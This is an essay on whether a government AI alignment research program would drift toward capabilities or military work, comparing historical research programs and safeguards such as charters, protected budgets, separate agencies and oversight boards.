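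In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of stations could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. New measurements soon showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. An American panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research program, and in 1959 DARPA, then called ARPA, started Vela. One part dealt with underground tests, and two others with explosions at high altitude and in space. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth found in *The Politics of Seismology* (2003) that US government funding for seismology rose thirtyfold between 1959 and 1961.

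Some of the money paid for a network of about 120 standard seismograph stations around the world. Instruments had differed so much from place to place that their records were hard to combine. With the network, scientists could compare records of the same event from dozens of stations, and any researcher could buy copies.

Much of the science consisted of learning to tell bombs from earthquakes. Seismologists measure the size of an event from both the fast waves that travel through the body of the Earth and the slower waves that travel along its surface. An earthquake, in which rock slips along a fault, produces stronger surface waves than an explosion, which pushes outward in all directions. If both measure 5 on the body-wave scale, the explosion will typically measure about one unit lower on the surface-wave scale, meaning its surface waves are about a tenth as high. For small events, the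 surface waves can be too faint to measure, which is why the argument over small tests lasted for decades.

Vela also changed geology. In 1967 Lynn Sykes, at Columbia University's Lamont observatory, used records from the new network to show that the sea floor slides along certain faults in the direction required by the theory of moving plates. This was spillover in the strict sense, because the sponsor hadn't set out to fund that discovery, and it was harmless.

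The program had a limited effect on arms control. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the first pair of Vela satellites went up about a week after the treaty took effect. The treaty left out underground tests, partly because the two sides could not agree on inspections. The United States then carried out most of its nuclear tests underground. Opponents of a complete ban also used detection research to argue against trusting any treaty, citing work on how a state might hide a test.

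The measurements were still useful twenty years later. A treaty signed in 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Seismologists estimate the yield Y of a test, in kilotons, from its body-wave magnitude m:

m = a + 0.75 × log₁₀ Y

The constant a depends on the rock. It is about 4.45 for the main Soviet test site and roughly 0.35 lower for the American one in Nevada, where hot rock under the site weakens the waves. A Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who converted that magnitude with the Nevada constant would get about 440 kilotons and conclude that the Soviets had cheated. Sykes and other university seismologists argued in public that the government was making this kind of error. They could do so because the earlier program had trained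 many of them and left records they could check.

Vela remained a detection program for several reasons, not all of which apply to alignment. The Pentagon wanted to know about Soviet tests with or without a treaty, so the program served both its own interests and arms control. Detection also had a clear measure of success. Finally, seismometers aren't weapons, so a sponsor who wanted to turn Vela into a weapons program would have had to start from scratch, and the government already had a weapons program elsewhere.

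### Did military money redirect physics?

Historians have argued for decades about whether military money changed the direction of whole sciences. Paul Forman began the modern debate in 1987 with *Behind Quantum Electronics*. He argued that between 1940 and 1960 the armed services enlarged American physics and turned it towards their own needs, while physicists still believed they chose their own problems.

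Part of Forman's evidence was that the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied almost all federal money for physical science at universities in the late 1940s. He also followed particular fields. Charles Townes's group at Columbia, which worked under a contract with the armed services, developed the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. The Navy wanted sources of shorter radio waves for radar and communications, and Townes had the idea for the maser while he was in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on the subject. Forman saw a pattern in such cases of physicists moving towards devices and techniques and away from a deeper understanding of nature.

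Daniel Kevles replied in 1990, in *Cold War and Hot Physics*. He accepted that defense money mattered enormously, especially after the Korean War began, but rejected the idea that it had led physics astray. That idea assumes that a science has a proper course, and Kevles thought there was no such thing. Physicists were partners in building the national-security state, and the state also paid for accelerators and other basic research with no obvious military use.

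Forman's financial evidence is hard to dispute, but Kevles is more convincing on whether military money distorted physics. Forman's claim depends on what physics would have been like without that money, which no one knows. Private patrons and a small civilian agency might have paid for purer physics, or for very little physics. The test of net harm for an alignment program has the same problem, because it depends on what would have happened without the program.

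Kevles's defense would not help an alignment program much, however, because such a program, unlike physics, would have a stated purpose. A critic could compare its work with that purpose without knowing what the natural course of computer science might have been.

In *Science on a Mission* (2021), a history of American oceanography, Naomi Oreskes examines what the Navy's money led scientists to learn and what it left them ignorant of. The Navy needed to hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones, so it paid generously for research on how sound travels through water, ocean currents and temperatures, and the shape of the sea floor. It had much less interest in marine life, so oceanographers who relied on its money learned less about that.

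Secrecy added to the ignorance, because the Navy classified detailed measurements of sea-floor depth that might have helped geologists accept sooner that continents move. At Lamont, Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp drew their maps of the ocean floor as landscape sketches, partly because they were not free to publish precise contours. Some scientists did steer Navy money towards their own questions, and Oreskes does not claim that they were mere servants. The research submarine *Alvin*, which the Navy paid for, later carried scientists to the first known hot springs on the deep sea floor.

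Her approach suggests that it is better to ask which topics a defense-funded alignment program neglects than whether its researchers feel free. Navy oceanographers often did feel free, and they produced excellent science, but the topics they studied were the ones that mattered for submarine operations. An alignment program could likewise publish first-rate work on how to keep attackers from tampering with a model while barely studying when a model is too dangerous to build, and reviewing the quality of its papers would not reveal the gap.

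Vela complicates the debate a little. Military money redirected seismology too, toward detecting nuclear tests, which seismologists hadn't chosen as their most important problem. Most people would say the change was for the better.

### A law against irrelevant research

Congress once tried to limit the military's influence on science, but in one respect strengthened it. In late 1969 Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, added the Mansfield Amendment to that year's defense authorization act. It barred the Pentagon from funding any research without "a direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation."

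Mansfield hoped that civilian agencies, especially the National Science Foundation, would take over the basic research that the Pentagon stopped funding. The foundation did take over a group of university materials research laboratories that ARPA had supported since 1960. But its budget did not grow enough to replace all the lost funding, and many scientists instead had to explain to the Pentagon why their work was useful in war.

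The Pentagon cancelled few projects outright. Its reviewers decided that nearly all of its research already met the test, which suggests either that the research had been military all along or that grant applicants can find a military use for almost anything. Congress softened the rule a year later, so that the secretary of defense only had to judge that a project had a "potential" relationship to a military function. Many computer scientists nevertheless remember ARPA becoming more cautious in the early 1970s and wanting results it could apply. The law's effect on the agency is hard to separate from the effects of the Vietnam War and tight budgets.

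An alignment researcher who studies whether models form hidden goals could easily show a potential military interest, which is all that current law requires. Under the 1969 wording, the researcher might have had to name a weapon or an operation that the work would serve. That description doesn't change the work at first. But it goes into the contract, reviewers judge the results by the contract, and after a few rounds the researcher may be studying hidden goals in targeting software because that work gets funded. The paperwork would then have turned the research toward military uses, which is the opposite of what the people who wrote the law would have intended.

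### What the cases can prove

Of these programs, only those whose founders mainly wanted to protect people from a danger can show whether programs founded for safety drift towards capability.

| Program | Founded mainly for protection? | Moved towards weapons or capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | No | It was there already |
| Biological program, 1942–1969 | Yes, with offense in view | Yes, within two years |
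| Project Vela | Yes | No |
| Strategic Computing | No | It was there already |
| Biodefense projects reported in 2001 | Yes | Disputed |

Excluding the disputed case, one of the two relevant programs drifted. Two cases are too few to rule out much about how often such programs drift. If they were a random sample, and every rate from 0% to 100% had seemed equally likely beforehand, a 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 9% to 91%.

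They weren't a random sample anyway. Historians wrote about these programs because something interesting happened in them, and a defensive program that quietly did its job for thirty years attracts few books. Let p be the true share of protective programs that drift, d the chance that a program which drifts becomes well known, and q the same chance for one that doesn't. The share of drift among the well-known programs is then

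(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × q)

If 20% of programs drift, and 60% of those become famous compared with 10% of the rest, then 60% of the famous programs will have drifted. A reader of history books would think drift is three times as common as it is. Secrecy can cause the opposite error. If programs that drift are more likely to be classified, historians might hear of only 10% of them, compared with 20% of the rest. Only 11% of the known programs would then have drifted, although the true rate is still 20%.

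To measure how often mission drift happens, someone would have to list every protective program an agency began in a given period, before knowing how each one ended, and then follow them all. Nobody appears to have published such a count for defense research. Without one, the well-documented cases show that some programs drifted, but not how common drift is.

The cases are more useful as evidence of how drift happens than of how often it happens. The biological program shows that sincere protective aims and a civilian agency may not prevent it, at least during a world war. The Manhattan Project suggests that a very large budget itself creates pressure to produce results. The designers of an alignment program should plan for both possibilities, whatever the true rate of drift is.

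The wartime biological program is the closest of these to an alignment program, especially one that would train its own powerful models. Its founders feared a real threat and wanted protection from it. They believed they had to produce some dangerous biological agents to defend against them, and Hammond gives nearly the same reason for having a government train models that misbehave. In both cases, studying a threat differs from possessing it mostly in the owner's intent.

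The resemblance has limits. Stimson raised the possibility of reprisals before the agency existed, and a program founded in peacetime might have stricter terms. But germ weapons had no other use, which made them fairly easy for Nixon to give up. Because a powerful model could also write software, analyze intelligence and run supply systems, many more people would object if a president tried to destroy it.

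A program that only tested other people's models would look more like Vela, though it would be slightly more likely to advance capabilities. No one could make a bomb more powerful by studying seismograph records, but a developer can train a model against a good alignment test. The resulting model may be more useful as well as safer, or it may only have learned to pass the test.

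## Whether charters and protected budgets hold

The wartime biological program had a civilian agency and a protective purpose, but no rule stopped the agency from asking for stockpiles. The founders of an alignment program could set stricter terms by writing limits into a charter, reserving part of the budget for alignment research, or giving alignment and capabilities work to separate organizations. Governments and companies have tried all three, with mixed results.

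### CERN's ban on military work

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has one of the strictest charters of any large research body. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available.

The convention limits CERN to a short list of activities, such as running particle accelerators, studying cosmic rays and training researchers. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and member governments promise not to try to influence them. Every member state must accept any amendment in writing. When the members revised the convention in 1971, they kept the wording of the military ban and the publication rule from the original text, available from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO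 (1960).

CERN's member states enforce these rules on each other. If two of them disagree about what the convention allows, and the council can't settle it, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice. Two thirds of the members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations. CERN's managers can't move money between budget headings without permission from a committee that includes every member state.

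Requiring everyone's agreement makes a rule hard to remove. If each of n governments would independently accept a change with probability p, the chance that all of them accept it is

pⁿ

If p is 90%, the chance is 28% for the 12 governments that founded CERN and 7% for 25. But governments that fear the same rival wouldn't decide independently, so a dozen close allies might all agree in the same month that their alignment laboratory should help with defense.

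CERN's ban on military work has lasted since 1954, but it has met little pressure. The members that wanted nuclear weapons had their own laboratories, and a proton collider is of little use to an army. CERN therefore shows that a government laboratory can keep such a ban when nobody badly wants to break it, but a frontier model would be immediately useful to an army.

The publication rule may be the more valuable part to copy. After the biodefense projects of 2001, outsiders had only the government's word that secret work was defensive. A secret project at CERN would break the convention whatever its purpose. It is much easier for a court or a journalist to check whether results have been published than to judge a scientist's intentions.

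A single country can't bind itself in the same way. Congress could write a similar ban into a statute, but a later Congress could repeal it with the president's signature. An alignment program that several countries founded by treaty would be harder to redirect, but supporters of a crash program think the world doesn't have time to negotiate one.

### OpenAI's mission meets its investors

OpenAI's founders wrote down a mission instead of a list of permitted activities. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) describes this mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and says the founders set up a nonprofit because they thought a public charity would serve it best. The company's 2018 charter added a promise to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. The charter also predicted that safety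 and security concerns would lead OpenAI to publish less, which is nearly the opposite of the publication rule in CERN's convention.

OpenAI is a private company that needed investors and paid its staff partly in equity. A federal program would not need investors or pay in equity, so OpenAI's history is limited evidence about how one would behave. It is better evidence of how a broad mission fares under competition than of how officials behave.

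OpenAI's nonprofit board was primarily responsible for enforcing the mission. In November 2023 it removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run the company without the staff.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California also had power over OpenAI, because states supervise charities. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). After talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control and that the business would become a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission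 as well as its shareholders.

This still weakened the mission. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, objected that the new company's directors would no longer have a primary duty to the mission. It also listed several safeguards whose future was unclear, including the promise to assist a safer project. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue them for getting the balance wrong.

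The attorneys general preserved some of the protections that OpenAI's original restructuring plan would have removed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions they obtained before the restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The directors must now put the mission ahead of shareholders in safety and security decisions, and the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. The campaign called this a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to the mission.

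Robert Weissman, who helps lead the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in 2023 and failed, which on balance supports his conclusion. The right to halt a release is more specific than the old mission, so outsiders can more easily tell whether the nonprofit uses it.

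OpenAI's mission was also easy to reinterpret because it was so broad. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure to pursue the mission against intense competition from companies focused on private gain. It may have believed this, since a laboratory can't benefit anyone if it runs out of money. But the same argument would justify almost any step that kept OpenAI competitive. CERN's mission was too specific for its managers to reinterpret it to include a weapons project.

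A federal alignment program would have no state attorney general supervising its mission. Congress, the courts and inspectors general would have to do that job.

In a second private case, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in the version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A serious argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only leave less careful ones in front. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, and the new policy no longer requires a pause then. Anthropic had written the pledge itself, and nobody outside the company could have kept it in place.

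### Five percent of the genome budget

The best-known protected research budget belongs to the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all of human DNA that began in 1990. The Institute of Medicine's *Society's Choices* (1995) put the project's expected cost at about $3 billion over 15 years. James Watson, who ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced in October 1988 that some of the money would go to studying the project's effects on society. According to Dolan et al. (2022), a working group on ethics followed three months later, and the first call for research proposals came two months after that.

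The ethics program's share of the budget was 3% at first, and no such project had reserved money for this purpose before. Jean McEwen, who later directed the program, wrote that it began "almost as an afterthought", as quoted by the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). Such a program is easy to cut when money gets tight, but in 1993 Congress required the funding by law and raised the share to at least 5%.

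*42 U.S.C. § 285s. Purpose of Institute* lets the director fall short of the 5% share in a year if too few ethics proposals pass the required reviews. The director has to certify this to one House committee and one Senate committee, which makes it hard to cut the share quietly.

The rule has worked. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) gives the protected sum for fiscal year 2023 as $23.53 million, thirty years after Congress passed the law. That is 5% of the institute's spending on outside research, which was therefore about $471 million. The choice of total affects how much money is protected. If an institute kept a quarter of its money for its own laboratories, 5% of the rest would be 3.75% of its whole budget.

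Evaluators were less satisfied with the program's influence. The paper on the program in *Society's Choices* was subtitled "A Missed Opportunity?" The NIH ran the Human Genome Project with the Energy Department, and in the 1990s a Joint NIH/DOE Committee reviewed the ethics program for both agencies. It found that the ethics working group's duties were far too broad for any single body, and that the group, as a subcommittee of the agencies' advisory committees, ranked too low for its intended role.

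The program did contribute to public policy. In 1993 a task force that the working group had set up recommended that insurers not use genetic information to deny people health coverage, and in 2008 Congress passed a law along those lines. But the reserved money paid for scholarship and gave the scholars no power to delay or change the genome research. An alignment team with a guaranteed budget could likewise publish for thirty years without being able to stop a training run.

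This budget was also under little pressure, because the sum was small and ethicists didn't compete with geneticists for sequencing machines. In a program that trained its own models, alignment researchers would compete with everyone else for processors.

### Twenty percent of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the next four years.

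OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to the team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, but people familiar with the team's work said it never received that much (Kahn, 2024). Quartz, citing the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that its allocation never came close to 20%. These sources were unnamed, and OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Quartz. But Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported on the day of Leike's posts that OpenAI had dissolved the team after ten months and would fold its work into other research.

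A later, even lower figure comes from daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which says a New Yorker investigation found that the team received 1–2% of the company's computing power. This report is second-hand, so it deserves less weight than the original claim that OpenAI fell far short.

The promise was vague as well as unenforceable. "Secured so far" fixed the amount at its July 2023 level, although the company expected to have much more computing power later. It was also unclear whether the team would get that amount every year or only once. Suppose a company with 100 units of annual computing capacity makes the same promise, then doubles its capacity each year.

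| Year | Company's capacity | Team's share with 20 units every year | Team's share with 20 units in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The company would keep its promise in both columns, even though alignment's share fell every year. A government that wanted to protect alignment's share of computing power would have to set it as a percentage of what the program uses each year.

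Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the promise. It wasn't a law or, as far as anyone has reported, a contract, and the company published no figures showing whether it was keeping its word. The team's leaders could complain internally and then resign. If OpenAI had been required to certify every shortfall to Congress, as the genome institute's director would be, it might still have refused the requests, but the public would have known within a year.

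### Dividing the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the late 1960s its experts worried that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, the fuel could melt through the reactor vessel, and perhaps through the concrete beneath it, unless an emergency system flooded the core in time. The AEC planned a reactor in Idaho to test whether such systems worked.

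According to an official history by the NRC, the regulator that later took over this work, the AEC diverted money from the test reactor and other safety research to the fast breeder, over the objections of its own safety staff. The breeder was a new type of reactor that would produce more fuel than it used, so the money moved from safety to capability within a single agency.

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran small preliminary tests on a simulated reactor core nine inches long. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak and never reached the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, and the AEC's regulatory staff thought they could soon resolve the problem. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even the congressional committee that supervised it. Power companies wanted faster licensing, and the AEC's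 chairman was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor.

An alignment program that also trained models could easily face the same temptation. While the director was asking for money for a larger model, a small experiment might suggest that a safety method fails. The director could truthfully say that the experiment was too small to prove anything, and leave the results unpublished.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and split its work between two new agencies. About 2,000 of its staff went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and about 6,300 went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the Energy Department three years later. According to the NRC's *Our History*, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the change. Critics distrusted the AEC, while Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license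 reactors faster. A similar alliance might be possible for AI if companies wanted a regulator whose approval the public would trust.

According to the official history, development priorities could no longer override safety decisions so easily after the separation. This is the regulator's judgment of itself, but it is believable because the new commission had no breeder reactor of its own to protect. The separation didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, when about half of a reactor's core melted. The commission responded with stricter rules on operator training and emergency planning. Wellock and Boyle (2025) add in *Atomic Fission* that both the commission and the Energy Department survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s.

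### The separation weakens after fifty years

President Trump has since brought the NRC much closer to the government's efforts to promote nuclear power. In June 2025 he fired Commissioner Chris Hanson. Hanson was the first commissioner a president had fired since 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Camacho (2026), in *How the NRC lost its independence*, reports that the White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them. If the White House and the NRC can't agree, the president decides. A senior legal adviser from the Energy Department also sits on a committee steering the NRC's reorganization. Three officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department.

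The administration defends this by arguing that excessive regulation has held nuclear power back for decades and that voters can hold a president responsible more easily than a commission. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chair of the NRC in January 2026, defended the commission's autonomy that June in Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* covers a change that lets companies reuse test data from Energy Department and Pentagon reactor projects when they apply for a license, though the NRC says it will still review the safety of each application independently. It is too early to tell whether the commission will remain independent in practice. The best test will be whether it ever rejects a design that the Energy Department has approved.

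The president weakened the separation between the two agencies by controlling who ran the NRC and which rules it could issue, even though Congress hadn't merged them or changed the NRC's legal duties. A statute that creates a separate organization may therefore not be enough to keep it independent.

The Supreme Court has made this kind of control easier. In June 2026 it voted six to three to uphold Trump's removal of a Federal Trade Commission member, although the law allowed removal only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent (Texas Public Radio, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). Critics cited in Clark, Cheuk and Farah's *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (2026) said presidents could use the ruling against the NRC.

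Congress therefore can't reliably protect the head of an American alignment agency from dismissal. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026) describes one remaining exception, for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power". An agency that only published research might conceivably qualify, but one that could stop a company's training run almost certainly wouldn't. Congress may be unable to give an agency both power over developers and protection from the president.

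### The NSA merges attack and defense

The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and protects the US government's own. These jobs conflict when the agency finds a flaw in widely used software. The staff who protect US communications would want the developer to fix the flaw, while the spies could use it to break into foreign computers. For years the NSA had a separate directorate for each job, both under the same director.

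In December 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about the NSA's surveillance, a review group appointed by President Obama advised the NSA to concentrate on foreign intelligence and recommended making its defensive branch a separate agency within the Defense Department. Just over two years later, Volz (2016) reported in *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations* that the NSA would instead combine its offensive and defensive operations.

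The NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, complained that the agency had built "walls of granite" between its branches, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NSA reorganizing with eye on digital threats* (2016). He wanted it to respond to threats faster, which was reasonable because people who break into networks know a lot about defending them. Representative Adam Schiff, a senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also supported the reorganization. ClearanceJobs reported that he thought the line between gathering intelligence and protecting information had almost disappeared in computer networks.

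MeriTalk's *The Driving Forces Behind NSA’s Reorganization* reports that about 3,000 of the NSA's defensive staff were to join its new Directorate of Operations. The rest of the defensive branch merged with the agency's technology staff, according to the signals intelligence blog Electrospaces (2023). Just Security's *When the NSA Merges Its Offense and Defense, Encryption Loses* warned that the people who set strong encryption standards would work inside an organization that spends far more on breaking them.

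Outsiders can't tell how much harm the merger did, because most of the evidence is secret. The earlier separation hadn't fully protected the defensive mission either. Snowden's documents suggested that, long before the merger, the agency had put a weakness into a public standard for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. In 2019 it set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate, which restored some of the defenders' separate standing. The agency had promised in its announcement (NSA, 2016) to remain preeminent in both missions, so its official purpose never changed.

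The NSA's two branches shared a director, who could merge them without a new law. The AEC's two halves also shared leaders until Congress gave each its own agency. An alignment division inside a larger AI program would be as vulnerable to a merger as the NSA's defensive branch was, however strong its internal protections looked at first.

### Who can remove the safeguard

The safeguards that lasted longest were mostly those that the organization itself couldn't remove.

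| Safeguard | Who could remove or weaken it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's ban on military work | All member states together | In force since 1954 |
| Genome ethics share | Congress | In force since 1993 |
| Separate nuclear regulator | Congress, or in practice the president | Firm for 50 years, then weaker |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The company, subject to two attorneys general | Weaker, with new limits |
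| Anthropic's pause pledge | The company | Dropped in 2026 |
| OpenAI's 20% promise | The company | Reportedly never kept |
| NSA's separate defensive branch | The agency's director | Merged in 2016 |

This pattern makes sense, but seven well-known cases can't prove it. The safeguards at the top also faced less pressure. Nobody knows whether CERN's members would have kept their ban if an accelerator had been the world's most valuable military asset.

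A crash program might need its safeguards for only a few years, which makes them more likely to hold. A rule with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 77% chance of lasting five years but only an 8% chance of lasting fifty. If the yearly chance of failure is 20%, which might be more realistic in a race, the chance of lasting five years falls to 33%.

An alignment program could also copy CERN's rules for changing its plans. CERN's members can redefine a research program with a two-thirds vote, but they must agree unanimously to lift the ban on military work. A charter for alignment research could let scientists revise their experiments easily but require a new act of Congress before the program trains a model above a stated size. As in Hammond's plan, that limit would have to fall as training methods improved, so the charter could let the program's managers lower it but not raise it.

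### Which kinds of drift each safeguard could stop

| Kind of drift | Charter | Protected budget | Separate organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation | Partly, if it limits training runs | Yes, if the reserved share is large | Yes, unless legislators move the money |
| Redefinition | Partly, if it lists permitted activities | No | Partly, if the sponsor doesn't choose its leaders |
| Transfer | Partly, if it bans military use | No | Partly, if it alone controls the weights |
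| Capability spillover | No | No | No |

A protected budget is the most direct defense against reallocation, but the protected share has to be large. In the imaginary program described earlier, alignment fell from 90% of the budget to 20% over five years. A 5% rule like the genome institute's would have made no difference, but a 50% rule would have taken effect in the third year and given alignment $4.5 billion instead of $1.8 billion in the fifth.

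The rule should cover processors as well as money. Suppose alignment and capabilities teams get $2 billion each. The alignment teams spend $1.6 billion on people and $0.4 billion on processors, while the capabilities teams spend everything on processors. Alignment then has half the money but only 17% of the computing power.

A large reserved share could, however, be more than researchers can spend. Half of a $5 billion program is $2.5 billion, far more than the applicants to Britain's Alignment Project could have spent. The director might therefore ask for an exemption in the first year. A smaller program would avoid this problem.

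A budget rule doesn't prevent redefinition, because somebody has to decide what counts as alignment. The imaginary program's director could count the cyber defense model as alignment research because running it exposed failures, and reach 50% without changing any of the work. A charter helps more if it lists concrete activities, as CERN's convention does. "Tests for deception in models that others have trained" leaves less room for argument than "research to make AI trustworthy". A separate agency helps if its leaders don't owe their jobs to someone who wants a different definition, but the NRC shows how hard this is to guarantee.

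A protected budget doesn't prevent a handover, because the program can spend the money exactly as the law requires and still give its model to someone else. A ban on military use would make it illegal to give the model to the Pentagon, but not to a civilian agency or a company. A separate agency could refuse to hand over weights that only it controlled, but a president could replace the person who refused. A program that holds no frontier weights avoids most of this danger without relying on anyone to refuse.

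### Why spillover gets through

Charters and protected budgets apply to the people inside a program, so they don't control spillover, which comes from what outsiders do with its results. Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989 to help physicists share information, and in 1993 CERN gave the software away. Companies and armies around the world now depend on it. None of this broke CERN's founding convention, which requires the laboratory to share its results and doesn't restrict who may use them.

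An alignment program could follow its rules and still advance capabilities. If it published a training method that made models more honest and also better at mathematics, a company could use the method within weeks, even though the program had spent its protected budget on alignment, under a charter that allowed the work, in an agency with no capabilities staff. A larger protected budget could even increase this spillover by paying for more research that companies could use.

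Secrecy would stop some of this, but it would also remove one of the best checks on the program. If the program had to publish every result, as CERN does, outsiders could notice if its papers shifted from AI deception to AI performance. But if it withheld any result that might improve capabilities, they couldn't tell whether a gap in its publications came from caution or from a shift toward capabilities work. The sponsor could still read the withheld results, so a rule meant to keep them from companies could give a military sponsor the first chance to use them.

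## Whether outside oversight holds

A rule keeping sensitive results from the public would be less worrying if an overseer with security clearance could read them and tell Congress why the program withheld them.

In the hypothetical five-year program, an oversight body that saw only total spending on alignment would have noticed nothing wrong for three years. To catch the change early, it would have needed records of what ran on the processors, including classified work, and permission to question the people who ran it. It would also have needed its own researchers, because judging whether a training run serves alignment takes technical knowledge. Without the power to withhold money or stop a run, it could only have complained, and if the sponsor could dismiss its members at will, they might have lost their jobs for complaining. The US AI center would not be independent enough for this role,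 since officials have reportedly asked its staff to report to a White House office.

Good access can make up for a small staff. Suppose a program labels all its large computing jobs as alignment research, though 20% of them are really capabilities work. An auditor who picks ten jobs at random, and can recognize capabilities work, has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

of finding at least one. If the director picks the ten jobs, the chance could be zero.

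### A board that can refuse

The most detailed design for this kind of oversight is in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). The paper assumes that the US government has brought all AGI development into a single project, without taking a position on whether it should, and proposes seven features to make that project less dangerous. The features draw on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and are meant to stop a project from building AGI carelessly. An alignment program would instead need features that stop it from turning into an AGI project.

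Her main proposal is for Congress to give binding authority to a civilian-led board of technical experts. The project would need the board's approval to train a large model at a new level of computation, or to use a finished model in its own research. At set points, such as before and after the main training run, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a particular use. A supermajority of the board would have to agree before work continued. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project would have to pause.

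A board like this would make it hard for an alignment program to slip into frontier training unnoticed. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants to limit the board, as far as possible, to technical safety, partly so that a few people don't gain too much power. Such a board would have to approve a safe training run even if the run had nothing to do with alignment. In the invented program, when the sponsor asked to use the model for cyber defense, the board could have considered only whether that use was safe.

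For an alignment program, Congress could require the board to also ask which alignment experiment needs the proposed model and why an existing one won't do. This would give the board more power than Hastings-Woodhouse intended, but only to refuse work outside the charter.

| Feature | Likely effect on drift in an alignment program |
|---|---|
| Regular reports on models' capabilities | Shows that models are getting stronger, but not why |
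| Emergency pauses and safety checkpoints | Stops dangerous runs, but not safe ones with the wrong purpose |
| Board with binding authority | Can stop reallocation and transfer if it also judges purpose |
| Internal audit and risk monitoring | Can detect reallocation and redefinition |
| Separate body to track rivals | Makes exaggerated claims about rivals less likely to cause drift |
| Research on verifying treaties | Little direct effect |
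| Plan for automated research | Can keep AI researchers on alignment tasks |

The reporting rule could still help overseers notice a shift toward capabilities work. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a report whenever the project's effective computation grows by a set multiple, and she cites OpenAI's practice of testing at every doubling. If reports were due at every doubling, a program that increased its largest run sixteenfold would have to file four, while one that only studied other people's models would file none.

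The separate body for tracking rivals could be important. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep it apart from the teams that build AGI, because those teams would have a reason to exaggerate foreign progress so that they could go faster. In the invented program, a report of rapid Chinese progress led the sponsor to ask for the model, and the director could not check the report.

### Auditors and dissenters

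Hastings-Woodhouse's audit proposal needs the least adaptation, because auditors already track spending and staffing. Under a 1978 law, inspectors general inside federal agencies can see their agency's records, issue subpoenas and take complaints from whistleblowers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits agencies for Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough expertise in AI, and suggests a special inspector general like those appointed for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank rescue. Such an auditor could compare alignment's share of computing from year to year, and notice if the program dropped tests for deception from its criteria for success.

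The auditor would have to work from computing records and interviews. Hastings-Woodhouse points out, in discussing treaties, that an inspector who visits an AI data center finds no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing.

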